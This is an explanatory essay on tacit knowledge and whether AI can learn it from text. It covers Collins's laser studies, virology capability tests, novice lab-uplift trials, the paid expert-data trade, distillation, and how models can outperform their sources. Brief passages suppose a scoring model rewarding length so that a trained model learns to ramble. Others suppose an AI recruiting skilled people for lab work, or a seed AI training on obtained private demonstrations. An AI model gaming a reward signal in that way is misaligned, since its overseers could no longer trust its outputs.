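In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

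In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how the technique for building the TEA laser reached Britain. He interviewed scientists at two government and five university laboratories that had built the laser or were building it. They all had access to a growing number of papers. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had got one to work that way.

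The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that had already built a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins traced twelve such transfers of knowledge, including those within North America, and in four of them somebody worked at another laboratory for a while. He heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a working laser, and both failed. Even contact with a successful laboratory didn't guarantee success, and many laboratories needed several visits.

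Some of what the visitors learned was surprisingly simple. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The lead between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long one has too much inductance (it resists rapid changes in current). Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the lead too long. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

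In another case, the written information misled people by being too exact. One design came with equations for the shape of the electrodes, so builders thought the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used pieces of aluminum banister rail, and both approaches worked.

One sentence could explain that the lead must be short, but it stayed out of the papers because the people who knew how to build the laser didn't realize that it mattered. Scientists left out other details because they were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article gives enough to prove you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a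 laser from it, but its scientists began by phoning the authors.

Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and he warned that a new experimental technique was an unusually good case for his argument. The study shows that a particular set of papers wasn't enough for a particular set of readers, which leaves open whether other papers could have been.

For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time when struck. They measured a "quality factor", which is higher the more slowly the ringing fades, of up to 400 million. No Western laboratory had measured more than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a team in Glasgow that tried to repeat the result. In 1998 the team spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the team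 still couldn't repeat it. They finally measured more than 100 million in June 1999, during another of the Russian's visits. Afterward a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present. Collins thought that adding a little more information to experimental reports would make such results easier to repeat.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge includes both what people haven't put into words and what they can't, and the difference matters for a machine that learns by reading. Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unsaid.

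Relational tacit knowledge, such as the length of the laser's lead, stays unsaid because of circumstances. The people who have it may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that others lack it. More text could supply any given piece, but nobody knows in advance which pieces a reader will need. Much of it is also missing from journals, because scientists are more likely to mention the length of a lead in an email to someone whose laser doesn't work. Most of the world's stored text is private messages and email.

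Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Collins points out that on a small asteroid, where a bicycle would fall very slowly, a rider could stay up by following written instructions. People can't think fast enough to do this on Earth, but computers can do the calculations in time, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. However, the formula for balancing doesn't specify how hard a robot should drive its motors, and writing about human hands contains even less that a robot could use directly. A machine would have to work out the rest from measurements of its body or by trial and error.

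Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding a bicycle in traffic, for example, requires a sense of when drivers will give way, which varies between cities and over time. In a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and describes individuals as parasites that feed on it. Collins thinks people can act according to social context, and machines can't, because people have this knowledge.

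Text seems able to supply more of this than Collins expected. In the 1974 paper he discussed the letter *x* in algebra, which stands for any number, but for the same number throughout one problem. It means the same thing in chalk as in ink, but a capital *X* may mean something else. Collins argued that if you try to write out all the rules, the list comes to resemble a list of every use of *x* that anyone has ever made, and that you can't learn from such a list how to use *x* in future. Language models learn from something close to that list, and they use *x* correctly in equations nobody has written before.

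Collins also argued, in a 2001 paper, that people could pass on abilities such as speaking their native language in well-formed phrases only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Pretraining is arguably a form of imitation, so Collins could reply that a language model has served a sort of apprenticeship, but the model did so without personal contact. A model still can't learn customs from text if they leave no trace in it or change after the training text was collected.

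### Fluency without practice

Collins also noticed how much a person can learn by talking. In 1972 he first visited laboratories where physicists were looking for gravitational waves, and he spent decades among them without doing their experiments. He and Robert Evans, a colleague at Cardiff University, called what he had gained "interactional expertise", which is fluency in the language of a specialty, acquired by talking with people who practice it. They called the ability to do the work "contributory expertise".

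In a test reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and the sociologist Harry Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine researchers in the field then compared the two sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

Someone can therefore answer specialists' questions convincingly without having done the work. This supports the argument from reading, since a language model hasn't done the work either. But it is also a reason for caution about tests that consist of questions, because Collins's answers were as good as a physicist's even though he couldn't have built a detector.

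Collins doubts that someone could gain this fluency from the technical literature, because he thinks it takes long conversation with the experts. But language models are also trained on a great deal of written conversation, including arguments in which specialists correct one another.

### Popper's libraries

The philosopher Karl Popper valued books much more highly. In the late 1960s he imagined two disasters. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools and everything they have learned, including how to use the tools. But the libraries survive, and so does people's ability to learn from them. Popper thought civilization could then recover, after much suffering. In the second, people lose the libraries too, and he expected no recovery for many thousands of years.

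If Popper is right, books contain most of what the survivors in his thought experiment would need to rebuild. But the survivors also have hands and plenty of time. When their first laser doesn't work, they can keep changing it until they discover that an electrical lead is too long. They can also still learn from books, an ability that already includes a lot of knowing-how if Ryle is right. So the thought experiment supports the idea that reading combined with practice would be enough, but it gives no reason to think that reading alone would be, or that the recovery would be quick.

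Readers can also learn things from a library that no author meant to teach. *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) gives the example of an internet forum. If you read one for long enough, you get a feel for its culture that you couldn't put into words.

Informal text is especially useful here because people use it to explain things when something has gone wrong. A paper about a working laser may not mention the lead, but someone will probably ask about it in a long discussion among people whose lasers don't work. Programmers have had such discussions in public for decades, and they write down nearly everything they make, which may be one reason language models became good at programming so early.

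The essay argues, however, that text probably doesn't capture most tacit knowledge. It also notes that people spend years specializing, and that nobody knows how well a good lawyer's tacit skills would help an AI that had to work as a doctor. It therefore predicts that AI will master occupations slowly, one after another, even if its general reasoning is superhuman.

### Troubleshooting on paper

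Working out why an experiment has failed is the kind of skill Collins saw people learn from one another. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published a written test of this skill, the Virology Capabilities Test, with questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. A random guess has between a 1 in 16 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, depending on the number of statements.

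Even experts scored only 21.1 percent on the test's questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even within their own specialties. The model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) did no better than other openly available models, but it still did about as well as the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest model remained highly capable in biology but showed no distinct jump.

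These are impressive results for systems that have never been in a laboratory. But virologists wrote down the answers, so the test can't cover knowledge that nobody can put into words. It measures relational knowledge, which people could write down but often don't. The test also put the experts at a disadvantage. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but they weren't allowed to ask a colleague, which is what Collins's laser builders had to do.

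### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on five tasks modeled on a virology project. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

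| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, is based on four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong's team calculated that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Other measurements suggest that the models did help somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people using models reached the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from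 0.74 to 2.62.

Tacit knowledge explains only some of this. Specialists had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. Video probably helped, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how someone holds their hands, and it isn't part of the written record. On another task, the models often got exact technical details wrong. People can write such details down, so these mistakes had little to do with tacit knowledge.

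### Why good answers may not help

A written test measures whether a model can answer a question that an expert has already worked out how to ask. For a novice to succeed in a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, ask about it, recognize whether the answer makes sense and then carry it out. Suppose a novice asks the right question 60 percent of the time, the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and the novice manages to follow a correct answer half the time. The chance of fixing the problem is then

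0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27

A perfect model would raise this only to 0.30. Teaching the novice to ask the right question every time would raise it to 0.45 with the current model.

The study by Zhang and colleagues separates some of these steps, because all of its tasks were done on a computer and required no manual skill. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were losing some of what the models could offer even before physical skill mattered.

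In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40 percent of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers would benefit more because they can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. An AI that needed laboratory work done could look for skilled people to do it, so the trial may underestimate what it could achieve. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and both models and people's ability to use them have improved since. But it shows that a model's high score on a written test isn't enough to predict what an inexperienced person will achieve with its help.

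### Knowing which research is worth doing

Researchers also develop a sense of which projects are worth doing, which they often find hard to explain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models have this sense. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by a model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' scores agreed with that choice about 77 percent of the time. The models agreed with it between about 41 and 60 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did best. Guessing would get 50 percent.

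The researchers' shared judgment was fairly weak. Before any discussion, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent among the judgments people were strongly confident about. The 77 percent figure comes from keeping only pairs with a large difference in score. So the test covers the clearer cases, and if experts have no common standard for the others, reading wouldn't teach a model one.

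Each proposal had been written in response to a question, and both the judges and the models were told not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models often preferred the one that answered it better. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If this figure and the overall 60 percent come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. That is well below chance, which suggests that it applied the wrong standard quite consistently. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

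A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Still, strength at other kinds of work doesn't seem to carry over. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here.

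Models do much better when they can run the experiments they propose. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment, a separate coding model ran it and reported the results, and the tested model decided what to try next. The best human expert on each task used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In TasteVal, a model that starts with a poor idea can learn that from the results and change course, while in TASTE it has to judge the idea from the text alone. But TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

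## Teaching a machine what was never written down

People often learn from other people what books leave out, as the laser builders did when they visited a working laboratory. AI companies now do something similar for their models by paying specialists to produce examples of their work and grade the models' attempts at it.

### What a teacher adds

Suppose a pupil works out 62 − 38 and gets 36. A textbook can't respond to this mistake, because it is the same for every reader. A good teacher notices that the pupil took the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The teacher might set 41 − 39 next, because the pupil's method gives 18, and the pupil can count from 39 to 41 to see that the answer is 2. The teacher can then show where the pupil's working went wrong.

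Developers do each of these things with models. They spot a misunderstanding by testing the model on many variations of a task and looking for a pattern in its failures. They then choose or commission more examples that target the weakness, preferably tasks the model sometimes gets right. To correct the model's attempts, they have someone score or rewrite them, then train the model on the results.

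Correction can teach things that expert examples leave out. Experts rarely get into the situations that a beginner's mistakes lead to, so their examples don't show how to recover. A model trained only to imitate experts may make a small mistake and then face a problem unlike any it has trained on.

Some misunderstandings are hard to spot because everything in the answer is correct. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a homeowner who moved out in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that the homeowner would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale takes longer than planned. The rule is public, and the agent had applied it. What it lacked was a good adviser's habit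 of asking what could go wrong. (Surge sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out such failures.)

### Project Mercury

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers for an effort code-named Project Mercury. According to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025), they built financial models, spreadsheets that calculate how a deal such as a restructuring or a stock market listing would affect a company's finances. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on building a spreadsheet.

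OpenAI paid the bankers $150 an hour and expected one spreadsheet a week. Each banker wrote a request in simple terms and then built the spreadsheet that answered it, following the industry's conventions down to the width of the margins and the italics on percentages. A reviewer commented on the work, and the banker fixed any problems before it went into OpenAI's systems.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses financial models to illustrate what it calls a gap in coverage. A dataset may contain many finished spreadsheets without showing how people build them.

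The Bloomberg article doesn't cover the training itself, but developers commonly use this kind of material as follows:

1. Specialists write demonstrations, each consisting of a request and a good response.
2. The model imitates them by learning to predict the specialists' responses, much as in pretraining.
3. Specialists write a rubric, a list of requirements with points for each.
4. The model practices on new requests through reinforcement learning, with a program or another model using the rubric to score its attempts.
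5. Specialists study the remaining failures and write new demonstrations or change the rubric.

Here is a made-up rubric for a merger spreadsheet, with two attempts.

| Requirement | Points | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balance sheet balances | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest payments depend on the debt outstanding | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The user can change the purchase price in one place | 1 | 0 | 1 |
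| Percentages are in italics | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Attempt B meets more of the requirements and would win if each were worth one point, but A scores higher because B makes a serious financial error. The weights therefore reflect some of the banker's judgment about what matters.

A model can learn from practice only if it already has some chance of success, as Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, so demonstrations usually come first. If that chance is one in a million, the probability of even one success in 1,000 attempts is about 0.1 percent, and the algorithm will probably have nothing to reinforce. If demonstrations raise the chance to one in a hundred, 1,000 attempts will include about ten successes. Partial credit also helps because it gives a poor attempt a higher score than a hopeless one.

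### Knowledge that experts can't explain

Builders of expert systems also got their knowledge from specialists, but somebody had to turn it into explicit rules. A specialist can demonstrate a skill without knowing the rules behind it, just as Polanyi's cyclist can ride without knowing the formula for balancing.

A specialist who can't write a rubric either may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Developers can train a separate model to predict these choices. It gives each attempt a score s, and the predicted chance that the specialist prefers A to B is

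1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a specialist chooses A is 73 percent, and if A scores three points more, it is 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the specialists' choices as well as possible, and the specialists never have to give their reasons.

The scoring model can get the specialists' reasons wrong, though. If specialists preferred longer answers because those were more thorough, it might learn to reward length, and a model trained on its scores would learn to ramble. The method also can't capture knowledge that never affects how specialists choose between the attempts they see.

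### The trade in expert work

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits specialists for AI developers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that make AI models, and its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By June, revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

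Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and its competitor Scale AI took in $870 million, as Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's story, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). That is about $410 million for the half-year. Even if every contractor earned as much as the Mercury bankers, about $150 an hour, that money would pay for 2.7 million hours of work. This is about 1,400 person-years, compared with the 2,000 that went into Cyc.

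Some of the data in this trade is poor. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese market, cites prices as high as 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for one record of a real user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a complex job that involves several programs. It also describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the pay was only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5 percent of that order was done carefully and the rest was padding. Buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data, and permanently drop suppliers whose data makes no difference.

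### Missing knowledge or slow learning

These companies still spend billions of dollars a year on specialists, even though they have already trained their models on a large share of the public record. So reading isn't enough, at least with current methods.

In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue attributes the weaknesses of today's models mainly to knowledge that was never recorded. DePue calls tacit knowledge and undocumented processes the internet's "dark matter", and argues that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. On this view, today's models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if they had trained on as much relevant material, so the speed of automation depends on how fast companies can collect it. DePue estimates, without giving a source, that AI developers pay data vendors about $7 billion a year, and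 expects total spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Reaching that level in four years would require spending to nearly double every year.

Patel puts more weight on how slowly models learn. He notes that data companies advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, and asks us to imagine needing a couple of decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of practice tasks to learn that skill. Plenty of advice on formatting Word documents has been published, so missing knowledge can't fully explain why models need so much training here.

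A better learning algorithm would remove most of the need for specialists if the trouble is that models learn slowly, but not if the knowledge is missing from what they read. Both views seem partly right, judging by how new accountants learn. After years of textbooks they still have a lot to learn on the job, so the books must leave something out. But a few colleagues can usually teach them, while a model needs far more teachers, which suggests that models also learn slowly.

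### Whose knowledge the general methods use

Language models seem to confirm what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson" in 2019, that general methods which use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge the lesson refers to. Developers stopped writing rules about language, but they train their models on text that people wrote, and increasingly on examples that people wrote specifically for training. Nobody can generate the facts about a country's tax law the way a chess program can generate as many games as it needs.

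Rogers argues that scaling up has made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge. Developers now select training text to raise a model's scores on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. Selecting text this way works well for common cases, but language has many rare ones, and developers don't know which they have missed. Sutton himself has said that language models are both a way to use massive computation and "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

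Rogers doesn't think synthetic text solves the problem. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Rogers argues that more generated summaries can teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in them have to keep coming from people. The experiments on rewriting documents mostly support this. The claim is too strong for mathematics, where a program can check a proof and models have found proofs that nobody had written, but it is much more convincing for facts such as how a hospital schedules its surgeons.

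### Paying for a lesson once

A company can afford to teach an AI a skill very inefficiently if it only has to do so once, whereas a bank has to train every new analyst separately. If each of 100 Mercury bankers works ten hours a week, they cost OpenAI about $7.8 million a year. If the resulting skill is used ten million times, that comes to less than 80 cents per use.

In an essay, Forethought estimates what it would take to collect the working knowledge of a whole occupation. If 1,000 people recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Forethought assumes that AI will by then learn as efficiently as a person, thanks to a period of automated AI research.

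Mercor's chief executive says there are more than 800 occupations in the United States (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Recording 1,000 people in each would involve 800,000 people, about one in 200 American workers, for a total of about 540 million hours. At $150 an hour, this would cost roughly $80 billion. It should cost less in practice, because people would be recording work they were doing anyway.

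Some lessons can't be shared so widely. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A recording of one insurer's claims department may be of little use to another insurer. A company also has good reason to keep its methods secret if they would help its competitors. Forethought notes that AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

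The essay suggests that an AI company could offer more for the data than the owner expects to earn from it, or could train a model that only the owner may use. The second option would require the AI company to repeat the training for each customer. A commenter on DePue's essay prefers a similar arrangement in which models learn on the job inside a company and nothing goes back to the developer.

Lessons also go out of date. Rogers says the changing world rules out "learn once and run forever". Tax advisers have to learn new rules every year, and so would a model that did their work.

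### From one machine to another

Once a model has learned a skill, a developer can copy its parameters. At two bytes each, Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 11 minutes. The copy can do everything the original can, including what specialists taught it but couldn't explain. People, by contrast, each have to learn from the beginning, which takes about two decades, and when experts die without teaching anyone, part of their knowledge is lost.

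However, parameters work only in a network of the same design, and combining two models is harder than copying one. If one copy learns bookkeeping and another learns contract law, adding both sets of changes to the original model may give it both skills, or the changes may interfere with each other.

Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, works between different designs. If the teacher model gives token i the probability q_i and the student gives it p_i, the student's error is

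−(q_1 ln p_1 + q_2 ln p_2 + …)

In ordinary training, q is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others, which gives the usual error of −ln p. A teacher's probabilities contain more information. After "The meeting is on", a page might continue with "Tuesday", while a teacher might give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6 and "Thursday" 0.3, so the student also learns that "Thursday" would have been reasonable. Outside users of a commercial model often see only the text it produces, but that text is still useful for training.

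Distillation is cheap because nobody has to hire the specialists again. But the student model only learns how the teacher model handles the requests somebody thinks to send, and a small student may lack the capacity to learn all of that.

Epoch estimates that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and Patel thinks distillation explains why. He argues that competitors can extract the effects of good data from a model's public output, but not training tricks or design details. The short lag is only indirect evidence for his view, since competitors also read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

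DePue, on the other hand, expects exclusive data to become a major advantage and different companies' models to become less alike. If Patel is right that data leaks easily through a model's answers, that advantage may not last long.

### Where the bottleneck is

Demonstrations and rubrics are files, so a developer can use them again to train its next model, whatever that model's design. In that sense, Project Mercury added to a private part of the written record. For a common skill that changes slowly, the difficult step is the first transfer from people to a machine, since copying the skill after that takes almost no effort.

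Many first transfers have yet to be made, and the rare cases may be the most valuable. DePue points out that a dataset that improves a system by only 1 percent can be worth a very high price if it lets the system do all of a job instead of 99 percent of it.

The difficulty can also arise when an AI discovers something. Forethought points out that current models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, not only from the original paper but from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers and programs that use it in different ways. A technique an AI had just invented would come with none of this, and a few AI-written papers would teach the next model much less. The AI would have to write a large and varied set of examples for its successor, which Forethought expects to slow progress but not stop it.

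A seed AI could start as a copy of an existing model instead of an untrained network, with the skills that specialists had already taught that model. If it also obtained a company's private demonstrations, it could train on them without hiring anyone, so these demonstrations are part of the content overhang, as books are. To learn skills that nobody had demonstrated, it would still need people to teach it or a way to practice.

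## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

Pretraining and expert demonstrations both teach a model by having it predict what people wrote. This suggests an objection to the argument that an AI could become superhuman by reading. If it learns by copying people, it might become as good as they are, but it is hard to see how it could become better.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes says that imitating human text gave language models powerful abilities quickly, "but with a natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which had nobody to copy. Most of the effort behind AlphaZero went into making it as good as a skilled person, and going far beyond that took very little more. He also points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doesn't think a language model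 trained on text without any grammar would do the same.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton write that the knowledge AI can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

A model limited to what people collectively know could still far exceed the ability of any one person. There is good evidence against the claim that a model trained to imitate people can't beat the best individual it learned from. The claim that it can't get beyond what people collectively know has held up better.

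### Predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that "imitation" is the wrong word for what language models do. He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer could have picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,051, but a model that reads the page sees 8,051 first and has to find the factors to predict what comes next. Factoring is harder than multiplying, and with primes hundreds of digits long it is so much harder that some encryption relies on the difficulty.

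Scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to record what happened, but someone who wanted to predict those results would need to understand the subject better than the scientists did. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, mentions the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion, which Johannes Kepler later discovered using Brahe's data. A model trained to predict Brahe's tables would do better if it found those laws too.

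A model can also predict people's mistakes without being as prone to them. Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your errors and can act them out without being as error-prone as you are.

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters objected that a hard task doesn't necessarily produce a capable learner. Another pointed out that nearly any task is also harder than being a human in this sense, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky accepted that reading. The remaining claim is that training keeps rewarding better predictions even after a model passes human level.

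The model improves only if the training algorithm can find the improvement. The algorithm works in small steps, and there may be no series of steps that leads to a model that can factor huge numbers. A model that never learns to factor them can still spread its probability over numbers that look plausible.

### Models already predict better than people

Language models became better than people at next-token prediction years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess each next token in passages from web pages and showed them the right answer after each guess. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than the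 others. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, perhaps because people aren't used to tokens that split words.

GPT-2 also seemed to predict text better than people, although it wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to consider all the plausible ones.

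The models' advantage seems to come mainly from memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which is easy to complete with "Tupelo" if you know where he was born. Language models have memorized far more such facts than any reader has. They also retain the text in their context with nearly perfect accuracy, so they can track every minor character in a long Russian novel. Unlike people, they predict the second copy of a repeated passage almost perfectly.

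Reading speed provides some evidence that language models can predict text better than people can. People slow down at words they don't expect, and for years a model that predicted text better was also better at predicting where readers would slow down. Studies since about 2022 have found the reverse, because newer models correctly predict words that surprise people. Proper names account for some of the mismatch. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary, since nobody had measured what each reader knew beforehand.

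Models have become superhuman at one task, predicting text, by reading alone. But this is weak evidence that they reason better than people. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, a model could predict text better than people because it stores more general knowledge, and still be bad at planning.

### Canceling out individual mistakes

A model can also beat people at the tasks they were doing when they produced the text. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) derives five ways this could happen. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three: a model can cancel out individual mistakes, rely on the right expert for each question, or combine knowledge that no single source had.

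To see how mistakes cancel, take a yes-or-no question and suppose that each source has a 60 percent chance of being right. Suppose also that the sources make their mistakes independently, so that one source's error tells you nothing about another's. With three sources, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

| Independent sources | Chance that the majority is right |
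|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

A language model learns something similar to a vote count. If 60 percent of the relevant pages contain the answer "yes" and 40 percent contain "no", the model learns to give "yes" a probability of about 0.6. If it then picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, it gives "yes" only 60 percent of the time and is no more reliable than its sources. If it always picks the most probable answer, it gives the majority answer, "yes", every time.

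Developers use a setting called temperature to control how often a model picks its most probable answer. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the chance of "yes" is 60 percent at a temperature of 1, 69 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.1.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that without this adjustment, there are conditions under which an imitator really can't beat its best source. Suppose k sources all answer the same questions equally often, and source i has an average score of R_i. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 in effect picks one source at random for each answer, so its own average score is

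(R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k) / k

A model that reproduces the mix of answers its sources give will score their average, which can't be higher than the best source's score. At a low enough sampling temperature, however, the model almost always chooses the most probable answer, so it can outperform every source if always choosing that answer would.

Voting doesn't help when sources share their mistakes, and it can reduce accuracy. Suppose each source has an 80 percent chance of being right on half the questions, but only a 40 percent chance on the other half, which involve a common misconception. Each source then averages 60 percent. With 101 sources, the majority is right on nearly all of the ordinary questions but on only about 2 percent of those with the misconception. Its overall score is 51 percent, which is worse than the 60 percent expected from picking one source at random.

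Copying causes a milder version of the problem. If each of 101 textbooks copies a claim from one of three earlier books, and the three are copied about equally often, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time instead of 98 percent.

### A made-up world

Abreu and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions by building a fictional world. They took a network of facts with a realistic structure and gave everything in it an invented name, so that no model could already know the facts. Then they simulated experts who each believed some true facts and some false ones, such as a fact with the wrong country in it. The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about people and places, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on these and tested how many of the true facts it could complete.

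In one experiment, each expert believed only 20 percent of the true facts. A model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80 percent of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. The right answer can be the most common one even if only about 20 of the 100 experts give it, because the other 80 are spread over many different wrong answers. When the model sampled answers in proportion to their probability (a temperature of 1), it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

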